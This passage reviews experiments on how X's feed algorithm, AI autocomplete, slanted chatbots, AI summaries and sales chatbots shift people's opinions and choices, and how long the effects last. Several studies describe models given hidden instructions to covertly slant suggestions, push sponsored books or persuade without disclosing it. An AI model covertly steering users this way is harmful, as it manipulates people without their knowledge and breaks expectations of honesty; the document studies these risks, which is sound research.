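Piccardi and colleagues changed one part of the feed, while Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's entire, unmodified ranking system in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited American users, recorded which tab they normally used, and paid them to use a randomly assigned one for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

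The study included two experiments. In one, some of the people who normally used the chronological feed had to switch the algorithm on, while the rest kept the chronological feed. In the other, some of the people who normally used the algorithmic feed had to switch the algorithm off. Earlier studies, including the one with Meta, had tested only switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching on (pp) | Effect of switching off (pp) |
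|---|---|---|
| Using X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Not holding a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Switching it on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index combining all the questions about policy and current events.

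The two effects probably differ in size, although similar effects can produce one significant result and one non-significant one. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 SD. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.017 SD, and the p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The switching-off experiment had 3,759 participants, about three times as many as the other, so it should have detected a full reversal.

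The conservative shift matches what the algorithm showed people. Some participants installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were 19.9% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were only 3.1% more common. Posts by political activists were 27.4% more common, and posts by news organisations were 58.1% less common. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement.

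### Why the two switches differ

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, none of them run by political activists. When she switches the algorithm on, it shows her posts by activists she has never heard of, and she follows five of them. If she later switches back to the chronological feed, the algorithm no longer selects what she sees, but she still follows those five activists, so their posts still appear in her feed.

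The data fit this account. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also compared what each group would see in a chronological feed. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm. People who switched it off mostly kept following the same accounts.

This changes how to interpret the 2020 result. Everyone in the Meta study had already been using an algorithmic feed, so any lasting effect on their views or the accounts they followed was present in both groups and cancelled out. The study therefore estimated the effect of stopping the algorithm for a few months, but could not measure what it had done to people since they joined. Gauthier and colleagues add that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation. That result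 also fits their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

In Piccardi and colleagues' study, by contrast, showing people more hostile posts and showing them fewer had roughly equal and opposite effects. This may be because the extension moved posts directly, whether or not the person followed the account that posted them.

However, the X experiment did not randomly assign people to their original feed. The 24% who used the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from other users. A cleaner test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users and, some weeks later, switch it off for a random half of them.

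The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identity may take longer than several weeks to change. X could have altered its algorithm during the study without the researchers knowing, a problem critics also raised about Meta. The study covered X only in the summer of 2023, under an owner whose preferences could affect the ranking. An algorithm that favoured liberal posts might have moved people the other way.

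### Assistants that finish people's sentences

Language models can also influence people who are writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. They could accept the suggestion word by word or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model favour social media for one group and criticise it for another.

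Compared with the control group, participants were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good if their assistant favoured it, and about twice as likely to argue that it is bad if their assistant was critical. Laziness explains part of this, since the effect on the text was nearly twice as large among people who finished in under 160 seconds as among those who took four to six minutes. But even the slower writers showed a clear effect, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

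The opinions people reported afterwards also shifted towards the assistant's slant. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved people by 0.19 SD in the other direction. The control group had no assistant, so comparing it with either assistant group mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having help. But the two assistants differed only in their slant, and they moved people in opposite directions.

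A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in 2026, fixed several weaknesses of the first. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, with or without suggestions that favoured it. The slanted suggestions moved their views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Because a five-point scale spans four points, this equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, similar to the effect of a whole conversation with GPT-4o in the British experiments. The comparison is rough because the topics and questions differed.

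To test whether the suggestions worked only by giving people new arguments, the researchers showed another group the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing. The list had a smaller effect than the suggestions, so writing with the assistant influenced people in some way beyond the information it gave them.

Views also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so this comparison is not randomized. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them. Those who accepted none probably started out further from the AI's position, so the comparison may understate the effect on them.

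In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before the writing task. They assigned each person one of four topics, such as the death penalty or fracking, and used GPT-4 to generate the suggestions. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side, but not in the control group. This makes it much less likely that the first result was specific to one topic or one model. Jakesch and several other members of the original team also worked on this experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

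None of these experiments establishes why the suggestions change people's minds. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinion to avoid contradicting their own text. The suggestions may also bring one side's arguments to mind. *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of how people write with AI, supports this last explanation. It reports that writers shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the ones the AI offers. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the slant was present from the first sentence and did not build up gradually. That is easier to explain if the assistant changed which ideas people started from than if it slowly convinced them.

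Suggestions also affect people who never see them. Anyone who read the posts in the 2023 experiment would have concluded that opinion about social media was more one-sided than it was. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studies such readers, and treats the change in how they see writers and the writers' opinions as a harm in itself.

### Chatbots that answer with a slant

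In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) described earlier evidence on autocomplete as mixed and tested chatbots instead. They had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. Participants knew only that they would be talking with an AI.

In the first task, people learned about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. They used the chatbot much like a search engine, and 80.7% began by asking what the topic was. Their opinions usually moved towards the model's slant, even when it conflicted with their party. For example, on topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift towards support, compared with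 Democrats who used the neutral one.

Slanted models could also move people who already leaned their way. The liberal model reduced Democrats' support for the conservative topics, but the conservative model did not detectably raise Republicans' support for them, probably because it was already high. The liberal model also did not raise support for topics that liberals usually favour beyond the level seen with the neutral model, because the neutral model had already moved both parties in that direction. A neutral model can still shift opinion, for instance if the plain facts about a law make it sound appealing. In such cases, the comparison measures only the difference between the two models' effects.

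In the second task, participants acted as a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. After talking with the conservative model, Democrats on average cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. After talking with the liberal model, Republicans cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These figures compare the first budget with the revised one, but most of the changes also differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

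The slanted models differed from the neutral one in what they emphasised. The conservative model talked more about security and safety, and the liberal one more about fairness. Their persuasion techniques were not noticeably different from the neutral model's. This makes the chatbot resemble a feed, since it influences people partly by choosing which considerations they see. The experiment can't separate the effect of emphasis from that of open advocacy, though, because 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget.

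### Summaries

A summary leaves things out, so it can change the impression a text gives without saying anything false. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) showed 2,004 people simulated search pages on four debated issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms, while a control group saw no summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its position. The size of the shift depended on how familiar people were with the issue and how much they trusted AI.

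The best-known result about summaries comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), which reports that people are 32% more likely to buy a product after reading an AI's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either reviews or summaries for products such as headsets and radios. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The difference is therefore 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 60%. These figures measure what people said they would buy, not actual purchases.

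This result is weak evidence about the average summary, because the researchers chose examples in which the summary had drastically changed the tone, for instance from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), found that such cases are rare. Models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics, and another model classified the tone of each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. GPT-3.5 turned a negative review into a positive summary in only 1.4% of cases. The most common change was from positive to neutral, at 7.4%.

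GPT-3.5 made 7.9% of the reviews sound better and 8.1% sound worse. If both kinds of change affect buyers equally, their effects would roughly cancel out across many products. A drastic change in tone can still affect what someone wants to buy, and a seller who could choose which summary to display could pick the more favourable one. But the experiment doesn't show that AI summaries increase sales in general. The models are also old, and newer ones may summarise more faithfully.

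How an AI talks about a product may affect people's choices more than merely showing it to them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose sponsored products 61.2% of the time in the condition designed to persuade them, but at most 26.8% of the time in the other conditions, where chance alone would give 20%.

### Whether people notice, and whether warnings help

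Most participants did not notice the influence. In Piccardi and colleagues' study, 74.2% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. Only 10% of Jakesch and colleagues' participants saw the suggestions as unbalanced when the assistant shared their view, and 30% when it did not. This makes it less likely that participants tailored their answers to what they thought the experiments were testing.

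Fisher and colleagues found more awareness of bias. When asked directly, 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot said it was biased, though some may have been guessing. The opinions and budgets of those who said so moved about as much as those of people who had not noticed. This is only weak evidence that awareness doesn't protect people, because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the bias.

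In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues randomly assigned some people to be told before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and others to be told immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither warning reduced the shift in opinion. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation.

Warnings have done better when a chatbot openly argues for something. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 people. Labelling the chatbot as an AI changed its persuasive effect by only 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08). Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced the effect by 6.8 points, and the people told this also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative. The warnings in *A light-touch AI literacy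 intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reduced persuasion by about half.

The difference may arise because people can argue back once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. An autocomplete tool doesn't seem like an opponent, and the words that influence its users are partly their own. This could also explain why warnings about sycophancy failed, since a chatbot that takes the user's side doesn't seem like an opponent either. The pattern comes from a handful of studies that differ in many other ways. Researchers could test the explanation by giving the same warning to people who read an argument in a chat and to people who see it as suggested text.

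If the explanation is right, a general warning about the bias may be less useful than pointing it out as it occurs. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might have to appear alongside the biased suggestions. Another option would be to suggest wording for both sides of an issue, which would not require writers to watch for bias.

### Reaching people by default

A feed shows people political posts even if they never ask about politics. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, and 32% of the posts they saw before the intervention concerned politics or social issues, which is about 50 a day. The researchers had excluded people with very little politics in their feeds, so the typical user would see fewer. Most people also never choose the algorithmic feed, since it is the default on X and 76% of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were already using it.

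A slanted chatbot can influence someone's view of a tax only if the tax comes up in the conversation. Fisher and colleagues ensured this by assigning the topic and requiring at least three messages. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert assistant needed an opening in the conversation, and 40% of the people assigned to it never provided one.

The difference is in how a system reaches people, not in whether it uses a language model. A search summary appears above the links whether or not the user wanted one, and an autocomplete tool can suggest text whenever someone pauses while writing an email, whatever the subject. These tools could combine a chatbot's ability to produce a slanted sentence on any topic with the reach of a feed. Any claim that this would shift opinion much in practice is an extrapolation for now, because people in the writing experiments used the assistant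 for one short essay on a topic the researchers had chosen. In ordinary use, few emails are about contested issues such as the death penalty, and writers who find the suggestions irritating can turn them off.

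## From changed opinions to changed behaviour, and how long effects last

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only opinions, a few minutes after the conversation, so they can't show whether people change their behaviour or how long the effect lasts. Behaviour matters to a charity that uses a chatbot to raise donations, and duration matters to a political campaign that uses one in the summer and wants the effect to last until polling day. A few research teams have studied these outcomes by giving participants a real action to take or by contacting them again weeks or months later.

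### Giving away part of a bonus

In the last experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional canvassers at fundraising. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. They told the AI to explain in concrete terms what an individual donation achieves.

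Of the 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked with the AI, 1,019 with a canvasser and 341 with a chatbot about something non-political. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). People who had talked with the AI were 6.0 percentage points more likely to donate than those who had talked with a canvasser, and those who donated also gave more.

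These figures make the AI more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is uncertain because the small control group makes both effects imprecise. Given the AI's lead of 14.7 points, it would be a little over twice as effective if the canvassers' true effect were at the top of its interval, and about eleven times as effective if it were at the bottom. The estimate of the lead is more precise (11.3 to 18.1) because it comes from comparing the two large groups directly.

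In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound, which may be weak evidence about real donations. AppcoUK's own record supports the objection. The firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children, or about £36.50 each, so a participant who gave away the whole bonus gave less than 3% of what the average donor gave. The participants had also only just earned the money. Giving up part of a bonus may feel quite different from handing over a bank card, and a canvasser's skill may lie mostly in getting people to hand over the card.

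An earlier experiment partly addresses this. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, randomly offered people bonuses of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. Talking with a persuasive AI raised donations by £0.08 on average, or 4.9 percentage points of the bonus. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, it raised them by £0.12, about 4% of the average bonus in that group. As a proportion of the bonus, the effect was therefore only slightly smaller when more money was at stake. But £4 is far less than £36.50, and the study provided every bonus, so the experiment can't show what people would do with money they already had.

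The AI's effect on donations was much smaller in this experiment than in the contest with canvassers. One likely reason is that the AI was trying to get people to sign a petition, and donations were a side effect.

### Signing a petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults in which the main outcome was whether people signed a petition. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

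A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In the first experiment, it also made people 11.3 points more likely to leave their donation with the petition's organisation instead of redirecting it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The evidence on effort was weaker. People could click up to 100 times to earn 3p per click for the organisation, and the conversation raised the average by 2.3 clicks. This effect was no longer statistically significant when the team left out a petition on child poverty.

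The petitions asked for personal details rather than bonus money, so they show that the AI's influence on behaviour isn't limited to what people do with small windfalls. Signing a petition still takes little effort, though, and the researchers paid people for the conversation that came before it.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the AI's effects on support for the petition and its effects on signing it. They were testing an assumption often made in research on persuasion, that whatever changes attitudes most will also change behaviour most. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

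These correlations are weak evidence on their own. Because they rest on so few data points, their 95% intervals are wide (about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79) and don't rule out a substantial link. The eight strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which would make any link hard to detect.

In the first experiment, telling the AI to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other prompts, but the two kinds of prompt had almost the same effect on signing (12 and 13 percentage points). In the second experiment, the factual strategy was again among the best at changing attitudes but had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies tested.

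| Strategy in the second experiment | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI chooses freely among all the strategies | +23.7 |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | +21.2 |
| Asking for a series of growing commitments | +20.6 |
| Giving facts about the issue | +16.2 |

Facts still had a large effect on whether people acted (16.2 points), but they lost the advantage they had with attitudes. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). The information-density explanation for AI's persuasiveness may therefore apply mainly to opinions. The AI that raised money for Save the Children also relied on facts, but about what a donation would do rather than about the issue.

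Some of the alternatives to factual argument are harder to defend because, by the definitions used here, they are closer to manipulation than a list of accurate facts would be. Asking for growing commitments works partly because people dislike going back on what they have just said, but the tactic gives them no new reason to support the petition. The researchers had also told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

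The AI also affected attitudes and behaviour mostly in different people. Support for the petition rose mainly among those who had not supported it before, while signing rose mainly among those who already had. A supporter may therefore sign without any change of opinion. This is close to EGAP's hypothetical example, in which a treatment changes one group's attitudes while a change of attitude alters another group's behaviour. Supporters' scores had less room to rise, but the team found that this did not explain the pattern. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

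Costello and colleagues found that an AI raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory without making them much more willing to post in support of it. Anyone who predicted behaviour from attitudes would have underestimated the AI's effect on petitions among supporters and overestimated its effect on willingness to post.

### Choosing a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers. In two experiments, 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to receive. The researchers chose a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better than the others on average. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

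| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without showing it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

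The second and third rows differ only in the chatbot's instructions, so comparing them isolates the effect of persuasion, an increase of 34.4 percentage points. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did not differ significantly. Labels and a warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Concealment lowered it by about 20 points but made the promotion much harder to spot.

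To find out how much people valued their choice, the researchers then offered them $1 to give up the book. The share who kept it ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no reliable difference between them. The researchers interpret this as a sign of real conviction, because people the AI had merely pressured into a choice should have given it up more readily. But most participants in every group took the dollar, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money. The chatbot was steering people among books that most of them barely wanted, which is probably much easier than changing a choice they care about.

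The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and repeated the offer. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of those people changed their minds. Most stood by a choice that the AI had influenced, though some resented the influence once they knew.

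The experiment measured which book people took, not whether an AI can get someone to buy a book they wouldn't otherwise have bought. Steering can still be worth a lot to a seller, because it can win sales from competitors when people have already decided to buy a book.

### Asking again later

Follow-ups still need a control group, since news and campaigns can change everyone's opinions in the meantime. Dividing the later effect by the immediate one gives the share of the effect that remains.

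An effect can still be detectable after most of it has faded, so researchers need one test for whether participants still differ from the control group and another for whether the difference has shrunk. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), which followed participants for two weeks, includes both tests.

| Outcome | Delay | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
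|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility, after talking with AI | 2 weeks | 0.187 points | 0.187 points | about 100% |
| Political attitudes, after talking with AI | 1 month | – | – | 36 to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory, after talking with AI | 2 months | 16.8 points | about 16.8 points | about 100% |
| Political attitudes, after talking with AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
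| Political attitudes, after talking with a human persuader | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | 5% |
| New donation, AI's lead over canvassers | about 4.5 months | 14.7 pp | 1.4 pp | 10%, possibly none |

The conspiracy result comes from the first experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The team asked people about their theory again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with an interval of roughly 2.3 points either way. However, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had gone back to their original beliefs, the effect would have been 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect.

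These figures predate the correction by Costello and colleagues. The correction reduces the number of people in this experiment from about 760 to 748, so it probably changes the result little.

The one-month figures come from the large British study of 2025. About 40% of the effect remained after a month.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. Of the 4,055 people in its first three experiments, 2,782 rated their attitudes again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's lead over the humans had fallen to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned, and the lead remained in checks for differences in who came back. The team had not preregistered this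 follow-up.

Even a small effect months later makes it less likely that participants in the original experiments moved the slider only to please the researchers. Anyone who had done so would have had little reason to do it again, especially as many participants had probably forgotten by then which side the chatbot took.

The follow-up also bears on whether people weigh an AI's many claims or are simply overwhelmed by them. Psychologists have found that changes of mind fade faster when people have not thought the arguments through. If the AI had mainly overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than that of human persuaders, who made far fewer claims. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. These estimates are too imprecise to settle much, because the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 26% for the AI and from zero to about 26% for the humans.

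About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the team gave participants a new £1 bonus and asked again how much they would donate. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. The interval for the AI's lead runs from −2.2 to 5.0 points, well below the original 14.7.

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study of 400 people, willingness to admit that they might be wrong rose after talking with an AI, with no detectable decay two weeks later. The best estimate is no decay, but the interval around it includes a loss of about half the effect.

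*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) followed people for two weeks after they had talked with a chatbot that favoured either moral duties or good consequences. The shift towards duties had partly faded by then, but people still favoured duties more than they had at the start. The shift towards consequences had not changed significantly. The paper suggests that people had internalised the arguments rather than merely complied. But each group had only about 60 people, so the apparent difference between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance.

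Some follow-ups can't show what share of the initial effect lasted. In a secondary experiment, Velez and colleagues directed people to discuss an issue other than basic income with a persuasive AI, and found an effect of 0.101 SD three weeks later. This is 28% of the 0.36 SD effect in their separate survey experiment, but people in that experiment had a single open conversation about basic income, so the percentage reflects differences between topics as well as the passage of time.

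### Why the results don't form one curve

The rows of the table do not form a single curve showing how persuasion by AI fades. If they did, people would keep about 40% of an effect after one month and all of it after two, which forgetting could not produce.

The political results don't fit a simple curve either. If an effect fell to 39% of its size every month, less than 1% would remain after five months, so an initial effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about 0.1, not the reported 1.9. Perhaps most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. But the two political studies used different models, issues and participants, and any of these differences could explain the mismatch.

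Changes in conspiracy beliefs may last longer because of the subject. Someone who learns why the flag seemed to wave during the moon landings is unlikely to come across a better argument for the hoax the following week. The state pension age, by contrast, stays in the news, so people keep hearing the arguments that the chatbot left out. The conversations in the conspiracy study may also have been more memorable because they dealt with a theory each person had chosen and the reasons they had given for it. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them by following both kinds of belief in the same experiment.

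The samples also differ. The conspiracy study recruited Americans who believed in a particular theory, while the political studies recruited British adults who might have started on either side or had no firm view. The donation follow-up measured a new decision rather than whether an opinion had lasted. Someone who gave 50p in the spring might still think just as highly of Save the Children in the autumn but feel they had already done their share.

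Measuring a reliable decay curve would require one team to use the same models on several topics and question the same people repeatedly. Randomly assigning people to different follow-up dates would also help, since answering the same questions many times may itself make their opinions less likely to change.

### What stays behind

People can keep a corrected belief without getting better at judging new claims. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), people judged true and false information before, during and after getting help from an AI, in sessions over four weeks. They were much more accurate with the AI's help. But when they judged new items without it later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week, more steeply than their accuracy before the help. Tiredness may explain part of this, because the unaided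 items came last, but the result doesn't support the idea that people learn to spot falsehoods by watching an AI refute them.

Actions can have consequences that outlast the change of mind behind them. A signature stays on a petition even if the signer loses interest by the following week, and a charity keeps the money whether or not the donor would give again. The lack of an effect on donations after four and a half months therefore does not undo the AI's effect on the day. For a campaigner, whether people can act on an opinion before the conversation ends may matter more than how long the opinion lasts. This is harder in an election, because a voter who talks with a chatbot in the summer has to wait until polling day, and much of the effect may have gone by then.

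## Effects in everyday use

In everyday use, unlike in most experiments, a persuasive conversation may never happen, because people have to open the chatbot, get onto the subject and read what it writes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance.

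A message's average effect on a population is the share of people who receive it multiplied by its average effect on them. If a conversation moves people's opinions by 10 points but only one person in a hundred has that conversation, average opinion moves by a tenth of a point.

Velez and colleagues argue that experiments on persuasion have long found larger effects than appear in the real world, and they cite two earlier papers as evidence. In the first, from 1959, the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments found large changes in attitudes while surveys of the public found small ones. He attributed the difference partly to experiments having a captive audience. In the second, from 2013, Jennifer Jerit, Jason Barabas and Scott Clifford compared laboratory and field experiments on media effects that ran at the same time.

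### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot platform to measure both reception and acceptance. Like commercial products, it had web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used an AI assistant could transfer their preferences from it.

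For the first four weeks, participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and fact-checking political claims, so that they would get used to it before it tried to influence them. Their trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The team then randomly assigned 1,422 people to eight weeks with the assistant that covertly opposed their view of universal basic income, 1,106 to the unmodified assistant, and 632 to the unmodified assistant followed by a single open conversation.

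The hidden instructions told the assistant to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes or automation and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. For example, a supporter of basic income who asked whether software would replace accountants might get an ordinary answer with a passing remark about the cost of paying everyone a regular income.

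The researchers had expected nearly everyone in this group to encounter such a remark, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

The assistant's remarks about basic income were also unevenly spread across people. People in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of them, or roughly 2.2 per person. If those mentions had been distributed at random, about 89% of people would have had at least one. People evidently differ widely in how often they talk to a chatbot about money and work.

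The effect of 0.034 SD is 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Its 95% interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069 SD, so the study is stronger evidence that the effect is small than that it exists. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect grew over time.

### Splitting the tenfold gap

Part of the tenfold gap between this effect and the 0.36 SD from one open conversation arises because many people never received the hidden message. To estimate how much, Velez and colleagues calculated a complier effect, the effect on people who received the message because they were assigned to it. They divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side. Among people who answered the final survey, assignment raised that share by 51 percentage points:

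0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.068 SD (the small difference is due to rounding).

| | Share reached | Effect per person reached | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | 51% | 0.068 SD | 0.034 SD |
| One open conversation | 100% | 0.36 SD | 0.36 SD |

Hidden persuasion therefore had less effect than one open conversation partly because the assistant didn't reach everyone (a factor of about 2, 100 ÷ 51) and partly because it had less effect on each person it reached (a factor of about 5, 0.36 ÷ 0.068). If it had reached everyone, and the people it missed had responded like those it reached, hidden persuasion would still have had only about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation.

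The calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that the hidden instructions affected people only through conversations in which the assistant argued its assigned side. This may not be quite true, because some people heard only hedged remarks that mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. If those remarks also influenced people, the instructions reached more than 51% and the effect per person was even smaller. The second assumption is that anyone who heard the argument without being assigned to the slanted assistant would also have heard it if assigned. This one is safe, since only about 1% of the other groups heard the argument.

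The factor of 5 is much less certain than the factor of 2. The interval for the complier effect runs from 0.000 to 0.136 SD, so an open conversation could be only 2.6 times as effective per person reached, or far more than 5 times as effective.

The effect was probably weaker partly because the remarks were short. In a typical hidden-persuasion conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many facts, they can fit few of them into a passing remark.

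Forgetting may also play a part. People in the open conversation answered the questions straight afterwards, while those in the hidden-persuasion group might have read their last persuasive remark weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When the team widened the window to seven days, the effect fell to 0.087 SD. The team did this analysis after seeing the results, and people who had talked about money the day before may differ from those who hadn't. Still, the pattern fits the rapid fading found in other studies of political attitudes.

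The team also tested whether people who received more hidden persuasion changed their minds more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third with the most predicted opportunities had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views did not move further. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message did little to persuade people who received it. However, the test is weak because its interval includes an increase of 0.038 SD for each standard deviation of predicted opportunities, which is more than the average effect.

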